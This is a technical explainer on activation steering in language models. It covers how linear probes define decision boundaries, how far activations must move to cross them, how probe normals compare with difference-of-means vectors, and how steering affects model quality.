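# Moving a language model's activations across a linear decision boundary, and what it costs in model quality

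## Activations, linear probes and steering vectors

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. It works by adding a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. Depending on the vector, the model might write less toxic text or refuse requests more often. The weights don't change, so removing the vector restores the original model.

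Each internal state of the model can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a flat boundary in that space separates the states that go with toxic text from those that go with harmless text, then steering away from toxicity means pushing points across the boundary, and the shortest push is perpendicular to it. This makes it possible to calculate how hard to steer. But the geometry alone doesn't determine whether the text changes as intended once the point has crossed, or how much unrelated ability the model loses.

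### One running vector per token

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the ones so far. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that is useful for understanding steering. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, passes it through a series of blocks, and converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both read the token's vector through a linear map, compute something, and add the result to the vector instead of replacing it.

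A token's vector at any depth is the sum of its starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream, and an *activation* here is its value for one token at one layer. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model often used in steering research, an activation is a list of 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers.

Experimenters usually steer in the residual stream because layers already write to it by addition. Later layers read an experimenter's vector the same way they read one written by an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues note that information persists in the stream unless another layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by reading a piece of information and writing its negative. A shift at layer 13 therefore reaches layer 14 and beyond, and attention carries its effects to later tokens, though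 it may not arrive intact.

Reading an activation means copying it during a run, and overwriting it means replacing it before the run continues. Marks and Tegmark (2023) overwrote activations in an experiment in *The Geometry of Truth*. They ran a model on a prompt ending with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and stored the activations. Then they ran it on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", replaced the activation at a single token and layer with the stored one, let the rest of the computation proceed, and recorded how far the model's preference moved between the words "TRUE" and "FALSE". Steering is milder because it keeps the activation $h$ and adds to it, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the coefficient. Since a model generates one token at a time and every new token passes through all the layers, the addition usually happens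 again at each step.

### Training a linear probe

To push activations across a boundary one first needs the boundary, and that comes from a linear probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of the larger model. The recipe is short. Collect texts with the trait and texts without it. Run each through the model and copy out the activation at one chosen layer and token position. Then fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, did this for toxicity with a small set of contrasting prompts, on the order of 100 pairs. The fit produces a weight vector $w$, with one number per dimension, and a single number $b$, the bias:

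$$P(\text{trait} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The logit is $w^\top h + b$. The probability is one half where the logit is zero, and these points form a hyperplane called the decision boundary. For any two points $h_1$ and $h_2$ on the boundary, $w^\top(h_1 - h_2) = 0$, so $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary and $w/\lVert w\rVert$ is its unit normal. Changing the bias $b$ shifts the boundary without rotating it.

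What the labels refer to is one detail of the fit that matters more for steering than for classification. Zhang and colleagues trained one version on activations sorted by what the prompt asked for, and another after checking that the model's replies actually had or lacked the trait. These versions have different boundaries, and only the second relates to what the model went on to write.

The number of examples also matters. A hyperplane can perfectly separate 200 points in general position in a 4,096-dimensional space however they are labelled, even at random. Accuracy on the training texts therefore says very little about a probe, which has to be judged on held-out texts. Perfect separation also leaves an unpenalised logistic regression with no finite solution, because the weights can keep growing as the probabilities approach 0 and 1. Researchers prevent this by penalising large weights.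 The penalty helps set $\lVert w\rVert$, and with it how quickly the probability changes as a point moves, so the distance an activation must move to reach "95% probability" depends partly on the penalty.

Normalising activations before fitting a probe can also lead to steering in the wrong direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe fitted on activations normalised so that every coordinate has mean zero and variance one, which is ordinary good practice. The probe's weights are perpendicular to the boundary in the rescaled space, but in the model's own coordinates the normal has entries $w_j/s_j$, where $w_j$ is the probe's weight for coordinate $j$ and $s_j$ is that coordinate's standard deviation. Adding the raw weights to the residual stream therefore moves activations at an angle to the normal.

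In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the use of a classifier's normal as the direction of a concept and named it the *concept activation vector*. They used it to analyze image classifiers, not to steer them. They trained a linear classifier to separate, for example, pictures of striped things from random pictures, took the vector orthogonal to its boundary, and computed the derivative of the network's "zebra" score in that direction. This derivative describes only the effect of an infinitesimal movement from a given activation. Steering adds a long vector to the residual stream, so it relies on the direction having the intended effect over a much larger distance.

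The vector also depends on which random negative examples are used to compute it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under mild assumptions, the vector's variance shrinks roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random negative examples. When $N$ is small, two runs on the same network and concept can yield noticeably different vectors.

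### The probe's normal and the difference of means

The other common source of a steering vector needs no classifier at all. Take the mean activation of the examples with the trait and subtract the mean of the examples without it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built the best-known version, CAA, on paired data. Each pair is a multiple-choice question that appears twice, once with the answer letter that matches the behaviour and once with the letter that doesn't. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts $p$ with positive and negative completions $c_p$ and $c_n$, the vector at layer $L$ is

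$$v_{MD} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n) \in \mathcal{D}} \big[\, a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n) \,\big],$$

where $a_L$ is the activation at the answer letter. Because the two prompts in a pair differ only in that letter, whatever they share cancels. When steering, CAA adds a multiple of this vector at every token after the user's prompt. The vector isn't scaled to unit length, so a coefficient of 2 for one behaviour and a coefficient of 2 for another are generally shifts of different sizes.

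In general, the two directions estimate different things. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) distinguish between the normal that *separates* two classes and the direction that *translates* a member of one class into its counterpart in the other. They show that the two coincide only in an ideal case, where the model represents everything else that varies in the data at right angles to the trait.

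A two-dimensional example shows how the difference of class means can point in a different direction from the normal of a separating boundary. In this example, every activation has the form $a(1,0) + f(1,1)$, where $a$ is $+1$ for texts with the trait and $-1$ for texts without it, and $f$ is a feature, such as formality, that varies independently of the trait. The difference of class means is $(2,0)$, which is the trait's direction. The line where the two coordinates are equal separates the classes perfectly, because the first coordinate minus the second is always $a$. The normal to this line points along $(1,-1)$, 45 degrees from the trait's direction.

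Moving the point $(-1,0)$, a neutral-formality text without the trait, to the boundary takes a shift of length 1 along the trait's direction. The perpendicular shift, $(0.5,-0.5)$, is the shortest, with a length of 0.71, but it ends at $(-0.5,-0.5)$, where $a=0$ and $f=-0.5$, so it also makes the text less formal. Choosing the perpendicular direction can therefore cause off-target effects even when the shift is no larger than needed to reach the boundary.

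Marks and Tegmark raise the same worry about logistic regression, which turns its boundary to avoid interference from the other feature. They also note that if $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their own class means, the direction that classifies well is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, the difference of means corrected for how the data spread. The correction doesn't change the direction when the spread is equal in all directions, but that isn't a safe assumption for a language model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes an advantage of the probe, which uses all the training activations and can find a better separation when the means summarise the classes poorly. That advantage applies to reading the trait, while the evidence so far leans towards difference of means for changing it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness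 and Alignment*, found across four models that the output was more sensitive to movement along difference-of-means directions than along probe normals of equal length.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes and steering vectors both assume that a trait corresponds to a direction. This assumption is usually called the linear representation hypothesis, and its popular form dates from 2022: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and they argue that much of this work relies on the hypothesis without testing it.

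The strong version of the claim, that networks represent *all* features linearly, is false on current evidence. Some language models, for instance, place the days of the week around a circle. The weak version, that networks represent *some* features linearly, is nearly impossible to refute, because any failed case can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues propose limiting the claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. They show why this matters with a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, where the result depends on how the feature is defined. Linear probes told black pieces from white ones with 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" pieces from "yours" with 99% accuracy.

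They also separate two claims: that a feature is linearly readable from the activations, and that the later layers use it to produce the output. A probe can establish the first, but only an intervention can settle the second. Steering requires both to be true. Theory offers little support, because the formal results on why linear structure arises mostly concern the last layer, while people mostly steer in the middle ones. It is therefore sensible to treat the hypothesis as a working assumption and test it in each case with steering experiments.

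### Measuring the damage

If the trait does change, researchers still have to check how the intervention affected the rest of the model, and each of the usual measures misses some effects.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

so a perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were picking among ten equally likely tokens. There are two ways to use it. One can have a second, unsteered model score the steered model's output, as Zhang and colleagues did, or one can have the steered model score a fixed text such as a set of Wikipedia articles. People read low values as fluency. But a sentence repeated forty times is very easy to predict, and so is a fluent falsehood or a bland reply that ignores the question. In Zhang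 and colleagues' toxicity tests some steered outputs had *lower* perplexity than the unsteered ones, which is hardly a sign that steering had improved the writing.

Multiple-choice benchmarks test knowledge more directly. The standard one is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which covers 57 subjects and gives four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Losses should be read against that baseline. A fall from 60% to 45%, for example, removes over 40% of the model's above-chance score. Panickssery and colleagues used a version with two options per question, which raises the baseline to 50%, and sampled ten questions per subject. On that version, a model that went from certainty about the right answers to guessing in one entire subject would lose less than one percentage point overall. More fundamentally, the model only has to choose between listed options, so one that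 can no longer write coherent prose can still pick the right letter.

Tasks with generated answers detect more of this damage. GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, requires the model to write out several steps and arrive at a number, so small disturbances at every token can accumulate. The score depends only on the final number, so bad reasoning that reaches the right answer gets full marks, while a correct answer gets none if the scoring script fails to recognise its format. GSM8K is also a poor measure of tact or knowledge of history.

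Finally, a second language model can judge the outputs. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate open-ended answers from 1 to 10 for how strongly they showed the target behaviour, and Shafran and Geva used a judge that scores fluency as 0, 1 or 2. A judge can assess free text that no answer key covers, but it has biases, for instance towards longer answers, and can miss factual errors. A three-point scale is also too coarse to show a mild decline, and a judge instructed to rate sycophancy does not rate anything else.

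### Three separate questions

A steering experiment can measure whether the shift moves the activation across the boundary, whether the output changes as intended, and what else changes. Papers often report only one of these results but draw conclusions about all three.

Given a linear probe's weights $w$ and bias $b$, we can calculate a shift that moves an activation to either side of the decision boundary, at any distance from it. The probe's output will change accordingly, but this follows from the probe's formula and doesn't show how the shift affects the model.

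The effect on the output depends on the later layers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) decomposed a probe for truthfulness and found that the features it weighted most overlapped only weakly with the features that drove the model's answers. An activation can therefore cross the boundary with little effect on the text. The text can also change without the activation crossing the boundary, because the later layers don't contain the probe and don't have to respond in any particular way when its probability passes one half.

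Tests can't show everything else that steering changes, because evaluators have to decide in advance which abilities to check. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering strengths that kept losses on three benchmarks within a set limit, and still found damage to abilities those benchmarks didn't cover.

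## How far an activation must move to cross the boundary

A linear probe gives an activation $x$ the probability $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$ of having a trait, and one can use $w$ and $b$ to calculate how far $x$ must move before that probability reaches a chosen value. For example, in two dimensions, a probe with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$ has the boundary $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 5$. An activation at $x = (-1,\ 0.5)$ has a logit of $-3 + 2 - 5 = -6$, which is a probability of about 0.0025. According to the probe, the trait is almost certainly absent, so an experimenter who wants the trait has to move the activation across the boundary.

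### Signed distance

The length of $w$ is $\lVert w\rVert = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the unit normal is $n = w/\lVert w\rVert = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. Moving a distance $t$ along $n$ changes the logit to

$$w^\top(x + tn) + b = (w^\top x + b) + t\lVert w\rVert,$$

because $w^\top n = \lVert w\rVert$. The logit reaches zero when $t = -(w^\top x + b)/\lVert w\rVert$. The signed distance of a point from the boundary is therefore

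$$d(x) = \frac{w^\top x + b}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

positive on the side with the trait and negative on the other. In the example it is $-6/5 = -1.2$. The logit is this distance multiplied by $\lVert w\rVert$, a factor that matters for every threshold other than one half.

Moving "perpendicular to the boundary", "along the normal" and "in the direction of $w$" all mean the same thing. Moving perpendicular to $w$, by contrast, means moving parallel to the boundary, which doesn't change the logit. For example, the vector $(4, -3)$ is perpendicular to $w = (3, 4)$, and a step of any length in that direction changes the logit by a multiple of $3\cdot 4 - 4\cdot 3 = 0$.

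### The shortest shift to a chosen probability

To reach probability $p$, the logit has to equal $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the inverse of the sigmoid. Write $g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - w^\top x - b$ for the gap between that target and the current logit. Any shift $\delta$ that lands on the target satisfies $w^\top \delta = g$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a dot product by the product of the lengths, so

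$$|g| = |w^\top\delta| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert \ge \frac{|g|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Equality holds only when $\delta$ is parallel to $w$. Setting $\delta = tw$ gives $t\lVert w\rVert^2 = g$, and the shortest shift is

$$\delta^* = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - w^\top x - b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

If the experimenter only requires a probability of at least $p$ and the activation already meets that requirement, no shift is needed. Otherwise, the shortest shift stops exactly at the threshold, because moving further along the normal only adds length. To remove a trait, the experimenter uses the same formula with a small $p$, which makes the target logit negative.

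*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states the case $p = 0.5$ as a lemma. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, work out what happens along any other direction. If a unit vector $q$ has cosine $c$ to the normal, each unit of movement along $q$ gains only $c$ units of distance towards the boundary, so the step grows by a factor of $1/|c|$. At a cosine of 0.5 every step doubles:

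| Target | Target logit | Step along the normal | Step at cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.5$ | 0 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| $p = 0.9$ | 2.20 | 1.64 | 3.28 |
| $p = 0.99$ | 4.60 | 2.12 | 4.24 |
| mirror image ($p \approx 0.9975$) | 6 | 2.40 | 4.80 |

The mirror image is the point equally far from the boundary on the other side, here $(0.44,\ 2.42)$. Most of the distance to $p = 0.9$ lies before the boundary. Beyond $p = 0.9$, each further 0.46 or so reduces $1 - p$ about tenfold, and no finite step reaches $p = 1$. In a real model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 to the normal, so crossing the boundary along it takes a step about 64 times as long as crossing along the normal.

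Steering methods that compute their own strength use this formula. Zhang and colleagues apply it with a single threshold. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) extends it to a range of allowed scores, moving any activation outside the range to the nearer end. The *LiSeCo* probe has no bias term, so the boundary at a probability of 0.5 passes through the origin, and multiplying an activation by a positive number never changes which side it is on. The paper's appendix also misprints the formula, using the probe's nonlinearity where the theorem correctly has its inverse. Implementing the appendix version with a sigmoid and a threshold of 0.9 would move an activation to a logit of 0.71 instead of 2.2, which gives a probability of only 0.67.

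The word "shortest" also assumes Euclidean length. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) quotes a general result for other measures of length. If length is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, the shortest route to the boundary in the example changes only the coordinate with the larger weight, raising $x_2$ by 1.5. If length is the largest change in any one coordinate, the shortest route raises both coordinates by 0.86. The shortest route follows $w$ only under the Euclidean measure, which may not be the right measure of how much a move disturbs a language model.

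### Why "p = 0.9" is not a fixed place

Double both $w$ and $b$, so that $w = (6, 8)$ and $b = -10$. The boundary is the same line, the classifier makes exactly the same decisions, and the distance from $x$ to the boundary is still 1.2. But the step to $p = 0.9$ shrinks from 1.64 to 1.42. The distance from the boundary to a threshold is

$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

and doubling $w$ has cut it from 0.44 to 0.22. Two researchers who both steer "to 90%", with the same boundary, can therefore apply different shifts. The mirror image depends only on the boundary, so it stays at 2.4.

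In practice, the penalty on large weights largely determines $\lVert w\rVert$. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tunes this penalty for each layer by choosing the value that gives the best accuracy on validation texts. Accuracy is a sensible criterion for finding a good direction, but it doesn't measure scale, because it only counts which side of the boundary each text falls on, and $w$ and $2w$ put every text on the same side. The scale that the threshold formula needs is therefore a by-product of this tuning.

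The paper's steering runs pushed activations towards a probe probability of either 0.9999 or 0.0001 on four datasets covering factual knowledge, hate speech, sarcasm and sentiment. Every activation ended in the target region, as the formula guarantees. The median step length ranged from about 3.6 to 12.4 across datasets and directions, and the longest step was 249. If an activation moved 249 units from one of those probabilities to the other, the probe's weight vector would be only about 0.07 long. A step that size could therefore come from a probe with a very short weight vector or from an activation that started unusually far from the boundary, and the step length alone doesn't show which.

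A probe is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of held-out texts scoring 0.9 have the trait. A common way to calibrate a probe is to divide every logit by one constant, chosen on held-out data. This rescales $w$ and $b$ together and so moves the boundary for every probability threshold except one half. Cheng and Amo Alonso instead train their probes on continuous scores from an external toxicity or sentiment classifier. With a label of 1, the training loss always falls as the logit grows, but with a label of 0.8, it rises again once the predicted probability passes 0.8. The weights are therefore less likely to grow without limit on separable data. Calibration describes activations the model produces without steering, so a steered activation with a reading of 0.9 doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of leading to text with the trait.

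The raw weight vector is a poor steering vector for a related reason, which is that its length measures steepness, in logits per unit of distance, while the length of a difference of means is itself a distance. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) illustrates a classifier whose weight vector points close to the ideal direction but is much too short to move examples from one class to the other. If every activation in a layer were ten times as large, the difference of means would be ten times as long, while an equivalent probe's weight vector would be a tenth as long. Dividing $w$ by its length and computing the step size separately avoids the problem.

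When a probe is fitted on standardised activations, its bias needs to be converted as well as its weights. Gao and colleagues convert the bias by subtracting from it the dot product of the converted weights and the mean activation. Converting only the weights gives the right direction but puts the boundary in the wrong place, so every computed step is off by the same amount.

### Several targets at once

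Experimenters often want to meet several requirements at once, such as making text less toxic while keeping it on topic. For each requirement, the activation must lie on one side of a linear boundary, and the shortest shift moves it to the nearest point that satisfies all of them.

Leaving a region is easier than entering one. *DeepFool* (2015), a method for fooling image classifiers, shows how to leave a region when a linear classifier has many classes. The points assigned to the current class form a region with flat faces, one for each competing class that borders it. An activation can leave by crossing any face, so the shortest distance out is the smallest of its distances to the planes, each given by the single-boundary formula. To enter a region, an activation must be on the right side of every face at once, and crossing the nearest face may leave it on the wrong side of another.

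When the targets are exact logits, there is still a closed form. Stack the probes' weight vectors as the rows of a matrix $W$ and the required changes in logit as a vector $g$. If no row is a combination of the others, the shortest shift is

$$\delta^* = W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} g.$$

The matrix $WW^\top$ accounts for the overlap between probes. Suppose two unit normals have a cosine of 0.5 and both distances need to increase by 1. Adding the two single-probe steps gives a shift of length 1.73, which raises each distance by 1.5, because each step also moves the activation along the other normal. The joint solution uses two thirds of each step and has length 1.15.

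Holding a second feature fixed can make the shift longer. Suppose the first coordinate in the running example stands for formality, which the experimenter wants to leave unchanged. Then only the second coordinate can move, and it has to rise by 1.5, whereas the diagonal shift has length 1.2. In general, if the fixed feature's direction has cosine $c$ with the normal, holding it fixed multiplies the length of the shift by $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The shift is about 5% longer at $c = 0.3$, 3.2 times as long at 0.95, and 7.1 times as long at 0.99. If the two directions are identical, no shift can cross the boundary while holding the feature fixed.

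For "at least" and "at most" targets, some requirements may not bind, and finding out which ones takes numerical optimisation. Zhang and colleagues use a standard solver to minimise the sum of the absolute strengths applied to each concept's unit vector. With three or more overlapping concepts, this doesn't always minimise the Euclidean length of the combined shift, so their shift can be slightly longer than necessary.

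Cheng and Amo Alonso first formulate steering at several layers as minimising the total squared shift across those layers, but they abandon this as intractable because each layer transforms the activation nonlinearly. Instead, they compute the shortest shift at each layer in turn. Each steered activation still ends in its allowed region, but the total squared shift is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible. For example, a slightly larger shift at layer 13 might have made several later ones unnecessary.

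### What a perpendicular step doesn't protect

A shift along the normal leaves a feature alone only if that feature's direction lies parallel to the boundary. For a feature with unit direction $u$, the activation's reading along $u$ changes by

$$u^\top\delta^* = \pm\lVert\delta^*\rVert\cos(u, n),$$

with the sign depending on which way the shift goes. In the example, with the first coordinate again standing for formality, the step of 1.2 to the boundary raises the reading for formality by $1.2 \times 0.6 = 0.72$, and going on to the mirror image raises it by 1.44.

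In high dimensions, this effect is smaller for unrelated features. At the typical cosine of 1/64 between random directions, a step of length 10 moves a feature by about 0.16. But the features that matter most are usually related to the trait. In nearly any collection of texts, toxicity correlates with informality, slang and certain topics, and a probe can put weight on all of them. Even a small movement can do harm if later layers amplify it.

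The shortest step, $\delta^*$, minimises how far the activation moves, but the damage depends on the direction of the move. Any other shift that reaches the same logit equals $\delta^*$ plus a sideways part parallel to the boundary. By Pythagoras, the sideways part makes the shift longer. It doesn't affect the probe's output, but it may affect the model's, for example by cancelling the change in formality. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses this freedom. It keeps the activation's length fixed and limits how far the edit can deviate from the steering direction, as measured by their cosine. Within that limit, it picks the edit that minimises its measure of damage to other features.

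The length of the activation changes too, by an amount that the probe's formula doesn't mention:

$$\lVert x+\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + 2x^\top\delta + \lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

The example activation starts with length 1.12 and reaches the boundary with length 1.49, a third longer, after rotating 53 degrees about the origin. Another activation, at $(-5,\ 3.5)$, also has a logit of $-6$, so it needs the same shift of $(0.72,\ 0.96)$, but it grows by only about 1% and rotates 11 degrees. The probe's logit is the same in both cases, before and after the shift, but the next layer receives very different inputs. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) argues that a coefficient is hard to interpret because the same coefficient produces different rotations and changes of length depending on where each token's activation starts.

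A more awkward problem is that a minimal shift may change the probe's reading without fully changing the behaviour. The shift doesn't move the activation in directions the probe ignores, so if the model represents toxicity partly in those directions, that part of the toxicity is unchanged. *DeepFool* uses the same formula to find the smallest change to an image that flips a classifier's decision, and its aim is to change the label while the picture still shows the same thing. An experimenter who steers a language model wants the behaviour itself to change, and uses the probe's reading as a sign that it has. This difference doesn't show that minimal shifts fail, but it is a reason to doubt that the smallest change to the activation must be the cleanest change to the behaviour.

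### When the difference of means is also the normal

The cosine rule gives the extra distance an activation must move to cross the probe's boundary when it is steered along the difference of means instead of the shortest path. This extra distance depends on how activations spread around their class means.

Suppose that activations with and without the trait follow Gaussian distributions with means $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. When one takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, the quadratic terms cancel, because both classes share $\Sigma$. What remains is a linear function of $x$ with weights

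$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), and its direction is the covariance-corrected difference of means that Marks and Tegmark used. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that logistic regression has the same direction in this model, given unlimited data. No score is more likely than LDA's to rank a random example with the trait above a random one without it.

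The two directions coincide exactly when $\Delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, which means that variation along the line between the two means is uncorrelated with variation at right angles to it. This can hold even when the spread differs between directions.

Suppose that in the running example the first coordinate has variance 4 within each class, the second has variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. For $w = (3,4)$ to be the LDA direction, the difference of means must be $\Sigma w = (12, 4)$. The cosine of the angle between this difference and the normal is 0.82, so reaching the boundary along it takes a step of 1.46 instead of 1.2. By Kantorovich's inequality, the cosine can't fall below $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(1+\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. This lower bound is 0.8 for $\kappa = 4$ and 0.2 for $\kappa = 100$, at which point a step along the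 difference of means could be five times the minimum length.

Bodin and colleagues prove that the directions coincide under a different pair of assumptions. The first is that all activations together form one elliptical cloud, with equal density at equal distance from the centre once the axes are rescaled. The second is that a plane perpendicular to one of the cloud's principal axes separates the classes perfectly. Reflecting any activation across that axis gives an equally likely activation in the same class, so the components perpendicular to the axis cancel in each class mean. Both means therefore lie on the axis, and their difference points along it.

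The authors call the second assumption mild because the axis may be one along which activations vary little, but it must still be exactly a principal axis, which is already most of the conclusion. The elliptical assumption also fits poorly with the usual picture of two separate clusters. If the plane cuts through a single elliptical cloud, activations lie right next to it on both sides, with no gap between the classes. The proposition shows that the difference of means gives the shortest crossing under some conditions, but not that fine-tuning data, the paper's preferred source of examples, meet those conditions.

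Measured angles vary a lot. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means layer by layer. The average cosine for compassion was 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model, while for honesty it was 0.94 and 0.80. A cosine of 0.99 lengthens the step by 1%, and a cosine of 0.80 lengthens it by 25%.

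The paper attributes the low value to class overlap rotating the boundary. In the Gaussian model, overlap alone can't do this, because halving $\Delta$ increases the overlap but halves $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ without changing its direction. The covariance must also be tilted, or the sample must be too small to estimate the true direction accurately.

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) reports an even wider range. The cosine with the difference of means was 0.86 for logistic regression, 0.80 for a support vector machine (a classifier that maximises the gap between classes), 0.70 for ridge regression and only 0.24 for LDA. In theory, logistic regression and LDA should agree. Sample size probably explains much of the disagreement, because the study's difference of means contrasts a concept prompt with 152 neutral words, and 152 examples can't determine a covariance matrix in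 thousands of dimensions. *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) gives the sampling variance of the estimated LDA direction as roughly proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$, so the estimate is noisiest in the directions where activations vary least.

The penalty is another reason for caution about these cosines. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma + \lambda I$. At $\lambda = 0$ this gives the LDA direction, and as $\lambda$ grows the direction turns towards the difference of means. Penalised logistic regression behaves similarly. A very strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, where the gradient of the training loss points along $\Delta$, so the fitted normal does too. A cosine near 1 may therefore result from untilted data or from a strong penalty, and readers can't tell which if the paper doesn't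 report the penalty.

### Measuring a step against natural variation

A step of 1.2 is large if activations normally vary by 0.1 in that direction and trivial if they vary by 50. For a shift of $\alpha v$, one can express its size in standard deviations as

$$\alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

With the variances of 4 and 1 from above, the step of 1.2 along the normal is 1.03 standard deviations long. The step of 1.46 along the difference of means is only 0.83 standard deviations long, because it goes mostly in the direction where activations vary more.

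Among all shifts that change the logit by $g$, the one that minimises $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is $g\,\Sigma w/(w^\top\Sigma w)$. If $w$ is the LDA direction $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, then $\Sigma w = \Delta$, so the difference of means is the shortest route to the boundary when length is measured in standard deviations. Choosing between $w$ and $\Delta$ therefore means choosing how to measure the size of a change. Shafran and Geva found that outputs respond more to difference-of-means directions than to probe normals of equal length. This may be because later layers mostly respond to directions in which activations naturally vary, but that is a conjecture.

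Fonseca Rivera and Africa derived the expression to study whether a model could detect that someone had steered it. They treat the activation for a given prompt as Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ and ask how well the best possible test could tell a steered activation from an unsteered one. The test's performance depends only on $\alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$, the size of the shift in standard deviations. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test would catch a shift of 1.03 standard deviations about 27% of the time and a shift of 3 about 91% of the time.

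They then fine-tuned models to report injected vectors. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at a coefficient of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. The formula predicts a sharp rise, but a detector that did not use covariance would probably produce one too, so the experiment supports the general picture more than the specific role of $\Sigma$.

For steering, a large value of the measure is a warning, because the later layers learned to process activations from the natural distribution and have seldom or never received one shifted by many standard deviations. The inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ magnifies directions with little variance, which a limited sample estimates worst, so researchers have to stabilise it, for instance with the same $\lambda I$ as before, and the result depends on how much they add. The result also depends on which variation $\Sigma$ describes. Fonseca Rivera and Africa use variation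 among prompts similar to the current one, whereas LDA uses the spread of a whole class. The narrower variation is usually smaller, so the same shift counts as more standard deviations.

### From the probe's value to the text

Cheng and Amo Alonso give a condition under which controlling the activation would also control the output. For every possible activation, the probe's value at the steered layer must equal the score of the text that the remaining layers produce from that activation. Keeping the probe's value within a range then keeps the text's score within that range.

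They describe the assumption as "rather strict". A linear probe has the same value everywhere on a plane parallel to its boundary, so the assumption requires the text's score to stay constant however far the activation moves along any of the thousands of directions in that plane, even at distances where a real model writes gibberish. An approximate match would be enough if it held for the activations that steering produces. To test that, one has to steer to a chosen threshold, generate text, and compare the text's score with the probe's.

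## Experiments that compute the shift from a threshold

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control), a steering method they first posted in 2024 and have since revised. They chose target ranges for the probe's score, steered three models into each range, and had separate classifiers score the resulting text. The activations always landed in the target range. The text's scores moved in the intended direction but didn't match the probe's.

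### What LiSeCo constrains

At each steered layer $t$, LiSeCo looks for the shortest shift $\delta_t$ that brings the probe's score into a range chosen by the user:

$$\min_{\delta_t}\ \lVert\delta_t\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad p_{\min} \le \sigma\big(w_t^\top(x_t+\delta_t)\big) \le p_{\max}.$$

Solving the problem separately for each layer, instead of jointly over all steered layers, avoids computing gradients through the model for every generated token. The solution for each layer is the closed-form step derived above.

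Cheng and Amo Alonso use "control" only for methods that guarantee a result, and "steering" for methods that only push in a direction. In their terms, LiSeCo controls activations because it guarantees that the probe's score at each steered layer falls in the chosen range. They hypothesize that the generated text will reflect these scores, and they test this by experiment.

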